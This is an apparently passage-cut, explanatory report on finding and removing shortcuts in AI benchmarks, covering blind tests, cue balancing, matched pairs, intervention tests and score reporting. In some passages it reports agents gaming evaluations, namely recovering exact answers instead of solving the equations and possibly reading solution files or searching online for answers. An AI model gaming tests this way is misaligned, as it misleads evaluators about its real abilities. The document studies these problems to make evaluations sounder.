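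Linghu and Wang traced each program's output back to the calculation that produced it. They also looked for errors below 10⁻¹⁴, because a numerical solution on a grid normally has a much larger error. This threshold picked out exactly the 125 recovered answers, but it works only when the reference is exact. On other tasks, where the reference was itself a numerical solution, some legitimate solvers matched it almost perfectly because they used an equivalent method.

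Reading the code was less reliable for complicated programs. Two experts reviewed 90 of these from several experiments. They agreed that 42 were invalid and disagreed about 47. Linghu and Wang then ran the programs on changed data and found that none of the 90 returned a recovered answer. Sixty-two solved the changed problem, while 28 worked only if the new data kept some feature of the original, such as its symmetry.

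Forbidding the shortcut lowered the overall pass rate by 1.7 percentage points but raised the share of runs that passed by solving the equation by 6.9 points. Of the 125 runs that had recovered the answer, 107 now passed with a numerical solution. The agent had usually been able to solve the equation but had taken an easier route that the rules allowed. Some agents in 4DCodeBench may likewise have been able to write simulations but chosen not to. A ban there might lower scores more, though, because an agent watching a video has to infer the law, whereas the equation tasks state it.

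### Designing an intervention test

Linghu and Wang also ran the agents' finished programs on new versions of the tasks without changing the code. This was possible because the agents had to write programs that accept a description of the problem as input. Of 64 attempts, 34 passed the original task, and all 34 also passed every new version.

The test was checked with programs built to fail it. One of these stored the original answer and adjusted it by scaling and shifting. It passed every version that changed only the strength of the source, the value at the boundary or the fineness of the grid, but failed all 64 tests that changed the problem more deeply, for example by moving a corner of the region. Raising the ball's speed from 2 to 2.4 m/s is also too weak a test, because a program could pass it by scaling or shifting a stored answer.

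A designer could adapt this method to scenes in video as follows:

1. Specify the program's inputs in advance, such as the ball's speed and the wall's position. Tell the agent that the evaluator will change them, but not how.
2. Choose changes that cause a new event, such as a collision. Linghu and Wang kept a deeper change only if the best scaled and shifted version of the old answer missed the new one by at least twice the permitted error.
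3. Ask only for what the video determines. If it shows no bounce, accept any reasonable rebound.
4. Include changes that should have no effect, such as moving a wall that the ball never approaches. This catches programs that react to every change.
5. Score events separately from positions. After several collisions, a tiny error in speed can become a large error in position, even if the physics is right.
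6. Run each program again with the true parameters. If it now succeeds, the problem was in the measurements. If it still fails, the problem is in the program's physics.
7. Keep the program unchanged throughout. A new video from the same generator is not a substitute, because the agent could fit a new path to it.

This kind of test measures how a program behaves when conditions change, whether or not recovering parameters counts as understanding. A program that uses formulas can still pass. After a ball with initial speed v hits a wall at distance w with restitution e, its position at time t is w − e(vt − w). For a speed of 4 m/s, this gives 3 − 0.8 × (4.8 − 3) = 1.56 m, the same as the simulator. A program that switches to this formula on contact would pass every test in the ball table without simulating anything. It would fail if there were a second wall behind the ball, unless the agent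 had written a rule for that too.

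## Changing the items and the scoring to remove a shortcut

When a probe solver shows that a shortcut works, the designer can repair the benchmark in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Repair | Effect on the shortcut | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove items | The questions it answers disappear | A smaller test with a different mix of abilities |
| Rebalance items | The cue is wrong as often as it is right | Ordinary photographs rarely contradict the cue |
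| Build matched pairs | A solver that misses the difference gets no credit | Pairs are hard to find, and one slip loses the whole pair |
| Vary the parameters a formula relies on | The formula lacks a value it needs | Some items may become impossible |
| Ask what the recovered parameters alone can't answer | The solver also needs the scene's structure | The designer must know what the changed scene would do |

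### Removing items

Brown and colleagues remove questions with a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning. It uses the bias scores from their Test-set Stress-Test, which are the probabilities that a text-only probe gives to the correct answers. The designer sets a budget B for the total number of removals, a batch size b and a threshold τ, then follows these steps:

1. Train the probe on the remaining questions and calculate a bias score for each one.
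2. Stop if the highest score is τ or lower.
3. Remove up to b questions, chosen mainly for their high scores.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the budget has run out.

Repeated scoring matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. Suppose "clock" is an option in ten questions and the correct answer in eight of them. Removing all eight at once creates a new pattern, because "clock" is wrong in both of the questions left. If the designer removes six of those eight and then scores the rest again, "clock" is correct in two of the remaining four and no longer helps a guesser.

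Brown and colleagues applied the procedure to VSI-Bench, the benchmark of indoor videos, and cut it from 3,056 questions to 2,119. They call the result VSI-Bench-Debiased. They then compared the two versions by testing LLaVA-Video-7B on each, before and after tuning the model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates.

| | Original, with video | Original, blind | Gap | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind | Gap |
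|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| After tuning | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 |

On the debiased version of VSI-Bench, the tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and the gap between its scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.6 points. But tuning still raised the blind score on this version by 11.7 points, about two-thirds of the 17.4 points it added with video, so many patterns survived. One reason may be that the bias scores came from the random forest, which had found fewer patterns in VSI-Bench than the language model had.

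A small drop on the debiased version is weak evidence that a model doesn't use shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models lost only 6.3 points, scoring 56.4% and 57.0%, and takes this as a sign of robust spatial ability. But LLaVA-Video lost 5.4 points before tuning and 8.4 after it, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model relies on patterns in the text. The model's blind score on the debiased version would be better evidence.

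Pruning also changes what the benchmark measures. Brown and colleagues removed 36.8% of the counting questions but only 26.2% of those about the order in which objects appear. They also removed size questions about objects whose sizes hardly vary, such as dishwashers and beds. The remaining questions test measurement better but are less representative of the objects in a home. The version matters too, since *ReTAC* (2026) describes the released VSI-Bench-Debiased v1 as having 2,362 questions.

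A filter based on one model may not remove shortcuts that another model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a multiple-choice law exam from which researchers removed the questions that one model could answer from the options alone. Shown only the options for the remaining questions, that model scored 20.4%, which was below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

The below-chance score shows another problem: a filter also removes sound questions that a blind model guessed correctly. A blind model gets a four-option question with no shortcut right a quarter of the time, so a designer who drops every question that one blind model answers correctly will lose about 25% of the sound questions. With five models that guess independently, dropping every question that any of them gets right would remove 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the sound questions. Averaging accuracy over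 several models, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces this problem. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, recommends a graded score that keeps a question if the video changes how the model answers, even if the model's blind guess was right.

Faulty questions tend to survive filtering, because a blind solver has no particular advantage on them. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key and the designer removes 400 sound ones, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 8.3%. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) studies searches that combine a picture with text describing a change to it. After filtering out the queries that a shortcut could solve, the researchers had people check the rest and remove invalid or overly broad ones.

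### Writing new questions

Instead of pruning VSI-Bench, the developers of *ReVSI* (2026) rebuilt it. They labelled the objects again by hand in 381 scenes and wrote new questions, with changes aimed at particular shortcuts:

- In the original counting questions, "2" is correct 53% of the time. ReVSI adds questions whose answer is 1 and questions that ask for the total of two kinds of object.
- For object size, ReVSI leaves out toilets, beds and other objects of nearly fixed size. For objects such as refrigerators, it deliberately includes unusual sizes.
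- For the distance between two objects, ReVSI drops distances under 1 m, because both objects are often visible in one frame and a solver can use cues in the flat picture.

ReVSI also drops the questions about the order objects appear in, which its developers regard as a test of timing more than of 3D space. ReVSI and VSI-Bench scores therefore cover different abilities.

Some improvements on the old benchmark, VSI-Bench, disappeared on the new one, ReVSI. SpaceR, a model tuned for spatial questions, scored 43.5% on VSI-Bench, compared with 37.7% for its base model. On ReVSI, it scored 30.5%, below the base model's 33.9%. ReVSI attributes such losses to both the habits that models learn from biased questions and the errors in the old labels, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

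In a more direct test of these habits, the developers removed every frame that contained the object to be counted, so the correct answer became zero. People got all of these questions right and GPT-5.2 got 74.0%, but the six specially tuned models scored between zero and 8.1%. Asking how many chairs there are implies that there is at least one, which may have misled some models, though it did not mislead people.

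Rebuilding the benchmark was expensive because people with expertise in 3D data did the labelling. The new scores also can't be compared directly with earlier results. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) uses ReVSI as its main test of spatial reasoning but also reports VSI-Bench scores to allow comparison with more of the older methods.

### Balancing a cue

The rule that the lower object is closer gets 512 of CV-Bench's 600 depth questions right, or 85.3%. If the designer keeps the 88 questions it gets wrong and a random 88 of the 512 it gets right, the rule scores 88/176, or 50%. In general, when a rule is right on a share q of N questions and q is more than half, balancing by removal leaves 2(1 − q)N questions. At q = 0.85, that is 30% of the benchmark. The designer could instead keep all 600 questions and add 424 on which the rule is wrong, so that the rule gets 512 of 1,024 right.

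Changing the scoring keeps every question. The designer calculates accuracy separately for the questions that agree with the cue and those that conflict with it, then averages the two figures. A solver that uses only the cue scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50%. In the audit by Min and colleagues, 363 questions agreed with the height cue and 65 conflicted with it. NVILA-Lite-2B scored 69.2% on all 428 questions, but the average of its two figures is 57.2%. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the score falls only from 97.0% to 94.5%. The drawback is that half of the new score depends on 65 questions, so each of them counts more than five times as much as a question that agrees with the cue.

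The difference between the two figures also measures how much a model relies on the cue. If A is accuracy on agreeing items and C is accuracy on conflicting items, the gap is g = A − C. With two options, a wrong answer to a conflicting item always matches the cue. In a balanced set, the share of answers that match the cue is therefore (A + 1 − C)/2, which equals ½ + g/2. Dan reports a gap of 35 points for GPT-5.5 on the medium scenes of *CueClash*, so 67.5% of the model's answers matched the cue.

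Suppose a solver follows the cue on a share r of the items and works out the rest properly, with accuracy a. Then A = r + (1 − r)a and C = (1 − r)a, so the gap g equals r. Under this model, GPT-5.5's scores of 96% and 61% would mean that it followed the cue on 35% of the items and got 94% of the others right.

This reading assumes that the two groups are equally hard. Dan adds that a solver would also show a gap if it corrected only partly for perspective, as people do. Dan's gaps for single relations are also uncertain by about 15 points either way, because each rests on only 120 items.

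Changing the cue gradually gives better evidence. Zou and Marttinen kept two objects at fixed depths and gradually made the farther one look larger or moved it lower in the picture. The models became increasingly likely to call it the closer one. Since the depths did not change, the object's apparent size or position must have affected the answers.

A designer has to balance the answers as well as the cue. Suppose 80 of 100 statements are true, and the cue is right on 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Following the cue scores 50%, but always answering "true" scores 80%. Dan avoided this by using equal numbers of true and false statements, with the cue right on half of each.

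Some of these groups are hard to fill. When Dan placed objects at random, the cues for four of the five relations gave the correct answer for 82–99% of the possible statements. The generator therefore had to deliberately create items where the cue and the correct answer conflict, which is why every misleading "touching" item involves a partly hidden object.

The number of groups also doubles with each added cue. Five cues that can each be right or wrong, combined with two possible answers, give 2⁶ = 64 groups. Balancing each cue on its own takes fewer items but can leave a combination of cues that still predicts the answer, as happened with the corners in the star-and-moon problem.

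*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), which concerns language data, argues that too little balancing leaves unwanted patterns in place and too much discards meaningful information. For example, height in the frame is a real sign of distance for objects on a floor. A benchmark balanced to remove this cue can show whether a model can judge distance without it, but the scores will understate how well the model does on ordinary photographs.

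### Chance scores for matched pairs

Take two nearly identical pictures with the same yes/no question, where the answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A solver that can't see the difference gets 50% of the items right on average, however it chooses its answers. Its pair accuracy depends on how often it changes its answer:

- If it always repeats its answer, it gets exactly one item right in every pair, so its pair accuracy is zero.
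- If it flips a fair coin for each item, it gets both right with probability ½ × ½ = 25%.
- If it guesses independently but says "yes" with probability p, the figure is p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, this is 9%.

All three cases follow from one formula. Let d be the probability that the solver gives different answers to the two items. When the answers differ, both are correct half the time, because the solver has no information about which picture is which. Its pair accuracy is therefore d/2. A solver that uses the fact that the items form a pair can always give different answers, so that d is 1 and it gets 50% of the pairs right by chance.

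If a solver guesses independently on a group of m items with k options each, it gets the whole group right with probability 1/kᵐ. If it sees the items together and knows that no two share an answer, it can guess among only k!/(k − m)! arrangements, so the probability rises to (k − m)!/k!. For three items with three options each, that is 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 27.

The scoring rule can change the chance level too. Winoground, a test from 2022, has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" would be such a pair. As *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) explains, a model scores how well each picture fits each caption. The model earns the group score for an item only if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. If the four scores are random, this happens one time in six.

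In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that this rule understates what models can do. They instead gave credit whenever the correct pairing of pictures and captions had the higher total score, which happens by chance half of the time. SigLIP-B16, a small image–caption model, rose from 10.25%, below the old chance level of 16.7%, to 67%, well above the new chance level of 50%. It therefore had relevant information that the stricter rule did not detect. GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

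But the new rule also lets a model use the fact that each picture has its own caption. Zhu and colleagues show that a model can also pass the stricter rule if it trains on its own best pairings during the test. A designer who wants to measure how well a model judges single pictures should present the items separately, in random order, and forbid training on them.

Pair accuracy also lowers the scores of good solvers. A solver that gets 90% of items right, with independent errors, gets both items right in only 81% of pairs.

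Pairing items doesn't remove a cue that changes along with the answer. If the closer object is lower in both pictures, a solver that picks the lower object still gets the pair right. The designer needs to hold the cue fixed while the answer changes. SpatialTunnel can do the opposite, swapping which object is higher while keeping their depths the same. The table gives the expected share of pairs in which a solver gets both items right, assuming two options and equally common answers.

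| Solver | Answer changes, cue stays the same | Cue reverses, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin for each item | 25% | 25% |
| Follows the cue | 0% | 0% |
| Judges correctly | 100% | 100% |

### Making a formula insufficient

Balancing and pairing work best on questions with a few options. When the answer is a number, a solver may still calculate it from one measurement. For example, the chair touches the floor at row 360, which is 120 pixels below the centre of the picture. If the focal length is always 800 pixels and the camera is always level and 1.5 m above the floor, the chair is 800 × 1.5/120 = 10 m away.

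The designer can prevent this by changing the camera's height h and its downward tilt φ from item to item. The distance along the floor is then h/tan(φ + arctan(120/800)). The same row now fits many distances:

| Camera height | Tilted 5° up | Level | Tilted 5° down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 16.2 m | 6.7 m | 4.2 m |
| 1.5 m | 24.3 m | 10.0 m | 6.2 m |
| 2.0 m | 32.4 m | 13.3 m | 8.3 m |

The variation has to be large compared with the scoring tolerance. If a level camera's height varies only between 1.45 m and 1.55 m and the benchmark accepts errors of up to 10%, a solver that assumes 1.5 m will always pass. Even if the height is spread evenly between 1 m and 2 m, a solver that assumes 1.8 m passes whenever the true height is above about 1.64 m, which is 36% of the time.

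Varying the camera in this way doesn't affect the rule that the lower of two objects on the floor is closer. To break that rule, the designer can add a second unknown, such as e, the object's height above the floor. For a level camera at 1.5 m, the distance becomes 800 × (1.5 − e)/120. Row 360 then fits both objects from the earlier example, the chair at 10 m and the wall lamp at 2 m, so the row alone can't determine both an object's height and its distance.

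The designer can also ask a question whose answer doesn't follow from the fitted numbers. Suppose a video shows a ball dropped from 1 m above a table that is 0.75 m high. The ball hits the tabletop after 0.45 seconds and bounces. The question is where the ball would be 0.5 seconds after release if the table weren't there. A curve fitted to the video puts the ball above the tabletop, because it has just bounced, but without the table it would be below that height and still falling. This applies the idea of an intervention test to a question with a written answer.

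A text-only model may answer this too, since things usually fall when they lose their support. The designer should therefore include scenes in which removing the table changes nothing, such as one where the ball lands beside it.

### Checking that people can still solve the item

Changing an item can make a formula fail by making the item impossible to solve. In the chair example, the question doesn't give the camera's height, so the picture must include something that lets the solver work it out, such as a door 2 m tall. Whatever the camera's tilt, the horizon crosses the door at the camera's own height, and parallel lines on the floor show where the horizon is. If a level camera shows 160 pixels of the door below the horizon and 40 above it, the camera is at 2 × 160/200 = 1.6 m. The chair is then 800 × 1.6/120 = 10.7 m away. The solver can still use a formula, but must now find the horizon,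 the door and the chair in the picture to apply it. If the benchmark is meant to test measurement from photographs, this calculation is the intended solution.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) faced the same problem when they searched the settings of image generators for scenes on which vision models fail. They point out that every setting has to leave the task solvable from the picture, or the search will just find ambiguous scenes. Their chair generator, for example, limits how much of a chair other objects can cover, so the legs are never the only part visible.

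The designer should check that each item contains enough information to determine the answer and that people can make out the evidence. For the first check, the designer can write a reference solver that receives exactly the information in the item and applies the correct geometry, as Dan did for the text inputs in *CueClash*. If this solver fails, the information doesn't determine the answer. For the second, the designer should test people on a sample of items that includes the most extreme camera settings. They should have the same tools as the models and be allowed to reply that they can't tell. If they do much worse at the extremes, the range of camera settings is too wide.

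People who write benchmark questions should see the same input as the models. ReVSI found that some VSI-Bench questions have no valid answer when a model receives only 16 or 32 frames of the video, because the object in the question doesn't appear in any of them. ReVSI has separate sets of questions for 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video.

*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory for pictures and conversation, automates part of this. One AI judge rejects any question that the text alone can answer, and another checks that the image and the question together are enough. Both judges can be wrong, so a designer would still need to test a sample of the questions on people.

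### Searching again after each repair

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when researchers suppress one of two shortcuts during training. Each picture showed a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, so an urban car was usually in an alley beside something like a fire hydrant.

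An ordinary network scored about 98% on pictures with the same mix. Li and colleagues then measured how far accuracy dropped when only the background or only the object was misleading. They compared this network with others trained to ignore the background by methods that had labels for the background but not for the object.

| Training | Drop with a misleading background | Drop with a misleading object |
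|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Group DRO | 4.2 points | 26.9 points |
| Domain-independent training | None | 27.0 points |
| Balancing by removing pictures | None | 36.4 points |
| Retraining the last layer | 9.8 points | 13.6 points |

Every method reduced the network's reliance on the background and increased its reliance on the object. This makes sense for balancing by removal, because removing pictures until the background is uninformative still leaves the object matching the car 95% of the time. When the methods had labels for the object only, they reduced reliance on the object and increased reliance on the background. With balancing by removal, for example, the drop caused by a misleading background rose to 60.2 points.

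Li and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks learn to use it. Training that discouraged the use of texture increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This evidence is much weaker because the class has only 50 test pictures, so a six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

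The study also describes a method that reduced both shortcuts in the car pictures. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines their outputs. However, the method requires knowing about each shortcut in advance.

These experiments changed how networks were trained, but removing items from a benchmark can strengthen another cue in the same way. Suppose that in CV-Bench the larger object is closer in 55% of the 512 questions that agree with the height cue and in 75% of the 88 that conflict with it. A solver that always picks the larger object would score 57.9% on the full set. If the designer balanced the height cue by keeping 88 questions of each kind, the same solver would score 65%.

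Something like this happened in ReVSI. Its developers calculated the score for always giving the most frequent answer to each kind of question, before and after the rebuild:

| Question | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | 62.1% | 52.2% |
| Object size | 29.9% | 17.4% |
| Room size | 33.1% | 20.9% |
| Relative direction | 47.9% | 31.9% |
| Distance between objects | 32.0% | 40.1% |

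Guessing became less useful for most kinds of question but more useful for distances, probably because ReVSI had removed very short distances to prevent a different shortcut. The score gives partial credit by relative error, so a guess of 2 m earns nothing when the true distance is 0.4 m.

After every repair, the designer should therefore search for shortcuts again by rerunning the blind tests, the cue rules and the formulas on the whole revised benchmark, including the kinds of question the repair was not meant to change. At least one probe solver should be new, because a probe that guided the repair will do badly on the revised items even if another solver can still use a shortcut in them.

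## Reporting the checks and repeating them after release

Readers can learn little from a headline score unless they can see how well a shortcut would have done on the same items. There is no settled format for reporting shortcut performance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a separate draft guide by the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

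For each type of item, a benchmark paper should give:

- the chance level under the scoring rule it uses
- the score of every probe solver, including the ones that failed
- the tested model's scores with and without the images, and an interval for the gap
- the share of blind responses that contained no usable answer

Leaving out the chance level can make very different benchmarks look alike. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran a small model without images on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. It kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse. After they subtracted chance from the scores, the figures fell to 27% and 66%, so BLINK depends much more on its images than MathVerse does.

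### Results for each type of item

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tested models on PoVisLE, a benchmark of questions about Polish culture and language. The results for the best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode, were:

| Question type | With images | Without images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9% | 29.1% | 0.4% |
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
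| Open-ended | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 71.5% | 31.8% | 16.8% |

Most of the 29.1% on multiple-choice questions, which seem to leak the most, could come from arbitrary but steady preferences for certain answers. Kołos and colleagues asked each question several times with the options rotated, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. With four options, a solver that guesses afresh each time passes with probability 1/4⁴, or 0.4%. This chance level is misleading, because a solver that knows nothing but always prefers the same answer, wherever it appears, passes a quarter of the time. The questions have 4.29 options on average, so such a solver would score at least 1/4.29, or 23%. The 12.1% on open-ended questions is better evidence of a leak, because there are no options to guess from.

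### An interval for the gap

Suppose a benchmark has 500 four-option questions, and a model gets 300 right with the images (60%) and 175 right without them (35%). To calculate an interval for the 25-point gap, the designer needs to know how the two sets of answers overlap:

| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with image | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong with image | 25 | 175 |

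Each question has a difference dᵢ of +1 if the model is right only with the image, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The mean difference is (150 − 25)/500 = 0.25. The mean of the squares is (150 + 25)/500 = 0.35, so the variance is 0.35 − 0.25² = 0.2875. The standard error is √(0.2875/500) = 0.024, and the 95% interval is 25 ± 1.96 × 2.4, or roughly 20.3 to 29.7 points.

Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would give 25 ± 6.0. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the interval of the paired difference instead of two error bars, which can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If several questions share an image, their results are not independent, so the designer should resample whole images to calculate the interval. Kołos and colleagues did this for PoVisLE's accuracy scores.

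### Releasing the individual answers

Outsiders can do these calculations if the designer releases every model's answer to every question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) used such records from three models to audit MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions. MMStar's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

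On 20.2% of the questions, the three models together were exactly as accurate without the images as with them. Some ties happen by chance, and when Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the no-image results across questions, an average of 17.0% still tied. Only the extra 3.2 points suggest a problem with particular questions. A tie also doesn't prove a leak, because on more than half of the tied questions every model was wrong both with and without the images.

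The audit also found 134 questions on which all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key. These questions are worth checking by hand, but the key may still be right, because models often make the same mistakes.

The share of tied questions rose to 34.4% when Degtiarev and colleagues left out GPT-5-nano, which had given no readable option in 67.5% of its blind answers. This is why the number of unusable answers belongs in the report.

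### A control is only as strong as its solver

For *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,853 four-option questions about video from camera glasses, such as where the wearer left an object. In their blind check, they gave the language model Qwen3-8B only the text of 1,017 questions, all from one of the ten participants. It scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the questions give away very little about their answers.

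The result supports the narrower conclusion that Qwen3-8B could not exploit the text of those questions. Alam and colleagues also tested much stronger models with video, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, which might find clues in the text that Qwen3-8B missed. One of the four options is also always "unanswerable", and a cautious model might choose it whenever it has no video. Its score would then equal the share of unanswerable questions, whether or not the text of the other questions gives away their answers.

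PoVisLE shows how much the choice of solver matters. Without images, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17.9%, close to the random baseline of 16.8%, while Qwen3.5-397B scored 31.8% on the same questions. A designer who had tested only Claude would have thought that the text alone was almost no help in answering them.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger control in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Their benchmark has 522 open-ended tasks about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two others. For the blind check, they used the model that did best with the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Its score fell from 53.6% with them to 6.6% without them.

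The published 95% intervals are ±4.1 points for the first score and ±1.5 for the second. If the two errors were independent, the gap would be 47.0 ± 4.4 points (√(4.1² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.4). Both runs used the same tasks, so the errors may be related, but the margin could not exceed about 4.1 + 1.5 = 5.6 points. The blind score was 2.4% for images and 11.7% for videos, so any search for leaks should start with the video tasks.

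This control's weak point is its prompt, which told the model not to guess if it lacked information. In the mirage experiments, models did worse when told that the image was missing, even though that prompt also invited them to guess. GPT-6 Astra might therefore have scored above 6.6% with the ordinary prompt.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Guo and colleagues ran the blind check three times, and an average of about 34 tasks passed per run. From a single run, a designer could not have told whether those tasks were leaky or had passed by luck. Across the three runs, 67 tasks passed at least once, but only 4 passed every time.

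The average of 6.6% implies about 103 passes in total, so about 28 tasks must have passed twice and 35 once. If the model had a 50% chance of passing each of 77 tasks on every attempt and always failed the rest, about 10 tasks would have passed three times, 29 twice and 29 once. The actual results are less consistent than this, which supports Guo and colleagues' view that most of the passes were guesses.

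The quoted passes fit this explanation. One question was whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" but changed its answer on the next two attempts. Another question was which side of a player a puck passed on. The blind model got this right once, while the same model with the video got it wrong all three times.

A third pass was partly due to a leak in the question's wording. It asks what had recently created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, which suggests a flood or mudslide. The model invented exposed roots and broken logs as evidence, and these happened to match the reference answer. This task needs rewording, unlike the question about the rower.

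Repeating a question reveals a guess only if the model's answer changes between attempts. A model that always answers "no" to yes/no questions will pass all three times whenever "no" is correct. To detect this, the designer can add a matched item whose correct answer is "yes". More attempts give a steadier average, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues collected eight responses per question from each of their five text-only models.

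### Models trained on similar items

The checks in a benchmark paper cover only the models available at the time. Later models may train on the released questions, or on new ones from the same templates, so someone needs to repeat the checks as new models appear.

A second blind test may not be enough. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested it on held-out problems. It scored 17.5% with the diagrams before training, and ordinary training added 23.8 points. Training with a plain grey rectangle in place of every diagram still added 12.5 points, about half as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles produced nearly four-fifths of the ordinary gain.

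The 3-billion-parameter model trained on grey rectangles still needed the diagrams at test time. Its score without any image rose by only 3.2 points, so the gap between its accuracy with and without images widened, even though it had seen no diagrams during this training. Better answer formatting doesn't explain the result, because the model kept about half of the ordinary gain on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer.

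A wider gap after training is therefore weak evidence that the training improved a model's vision. Developers who claim such an improvement should repeat the training without the images and report how much of the gain remains.

### Fresh items from new seeds

A benchmark with a procedural generator can replace its items with little effort. The generator's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so a new seed gives new items. *ShapeCodeBench* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can write a short program that redraws a picture of black circles and squares. Its generator can produce all 150 pictures in under a second, and a program scores the answers.

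A model can pass with memorised answers if the test uses the published seeds, because anyone can generate the same pictures and their programs in advance. To prevent this, a designer should choose a new seed once the model is final, then publish it with the results so that others can recreate the test.

The new set must also be large enough to reveal memorisation. If a model scores about 50% on an old and a new set of 150 items each, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±11 points. With 5,000 items in each set, it is about ±2 points.

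Changing the seeds does not prevent a shortcut whose formula works for every seed. Kumar wrote a simple solver that finds each connected black region and measures how much of its bounding box it fills. A solid square fills the whole box, and a solid circle fills π/4 of it, or about 79%. This solver exactly reproduced 26% of the easy pictures, in which the shapes are separate, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each reproduced at most 8%. The solver should do about as well on any new set of easy pictures.

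This solver is a shortcut only if the benchmark claims to measure more than reading shapes from clean drawings. Kumar acknowledges that new seeds also do not stop a model from learning the generator's patterns. The designer would have to change the generator to deal with either problem, as with the varied camera heights and tilts in the chair example.

### Private test sets and outside scrutiny

Designers who can't generate new items often keep the test questions private. This makes the answers less likely to end up in training data, but it does not remove patterns that the private questions share with public ones, like the patterns the text-only chest X-ray model used.

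Keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. Degtiarev and colleagues could identify suspect labels in MMStar because its questions are public. Kołos and colleagues released 406 of PoVisLE's questions and held back 1,960. But only 10% of the public questions are open-ended, compared with 31% of the private ones, so an audit of the public part may not apply to the rest. Releasing a random sample of each question type would be more useful to auditors.

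Another option is for a neutral organisation to hold the data and run the tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes such a service, which publishes each model's scores with the metric and a measure of uncertainty. The service began in July 2026 with three tests, including one on events in video, and results from one model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these tests may not carry over to new data. A host could also publish scores from blind tests and probe solvers run on the private items, to allow some scrutiny without releasing the questions.

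### Models that can run code and search files

A model with tools may be able to use shortcuts that were unavailable when the designer ran the checks, such as measuring pixels exactly and applying a formula. Guo and colleagues found that running models as agents, with tools for inspecting the images and videos, raised their scores by 4.9 to 20.5 points on 388 of the tasks. These gains could reflect better inspection, which the benchmark may be meant to allow, but they show that a score depends on both the model and its tools. The designer should give the blind solver the same tools.

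An agent may also find the answer without solving the task. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives the examples of searching for answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. It recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the environment, and checking the transcripts for cheating.

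ShapeCodeBench shows how easily a benchmark can leave its answers where the model can read them. Its generator saves each picture with a file containing the correct program, and Kumar gave Claude Opus 4.7 permission to read the sample folder. Claude didn't reproduce any of the 150 pictures exactly, so there is no sign that it used these files.

In 4DCodeBench, Shen and colleagues started each agent in an isolated container with an empty workspace. The agent could read the video and offline documentation but not change the video. This isolation helps prevent an agent from looking up the answer, but it does not prevent the agent from fitting a curve to the motion, so the designer still needs intervention tests.

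### Checklist for reading a reported score

- What would guessing score under the same rules, including a solver that always prefers the same answer?
- Was the blind solver as strong as the best model tested, and did it answer the whole test set more than once?
- How large is the gap between sighted and blind accuracy, and how wide is its interval?
- Which simple cues and formulas did the designers try, and how well did each do on each type of item?
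- Did the model train on similar items, and how much would it have gained from the same training without images?
- Could the model run code, use the internet or read other files during the test?
- Which version of the benchmark does the score come from, and has anyone repeated the checks since its release?
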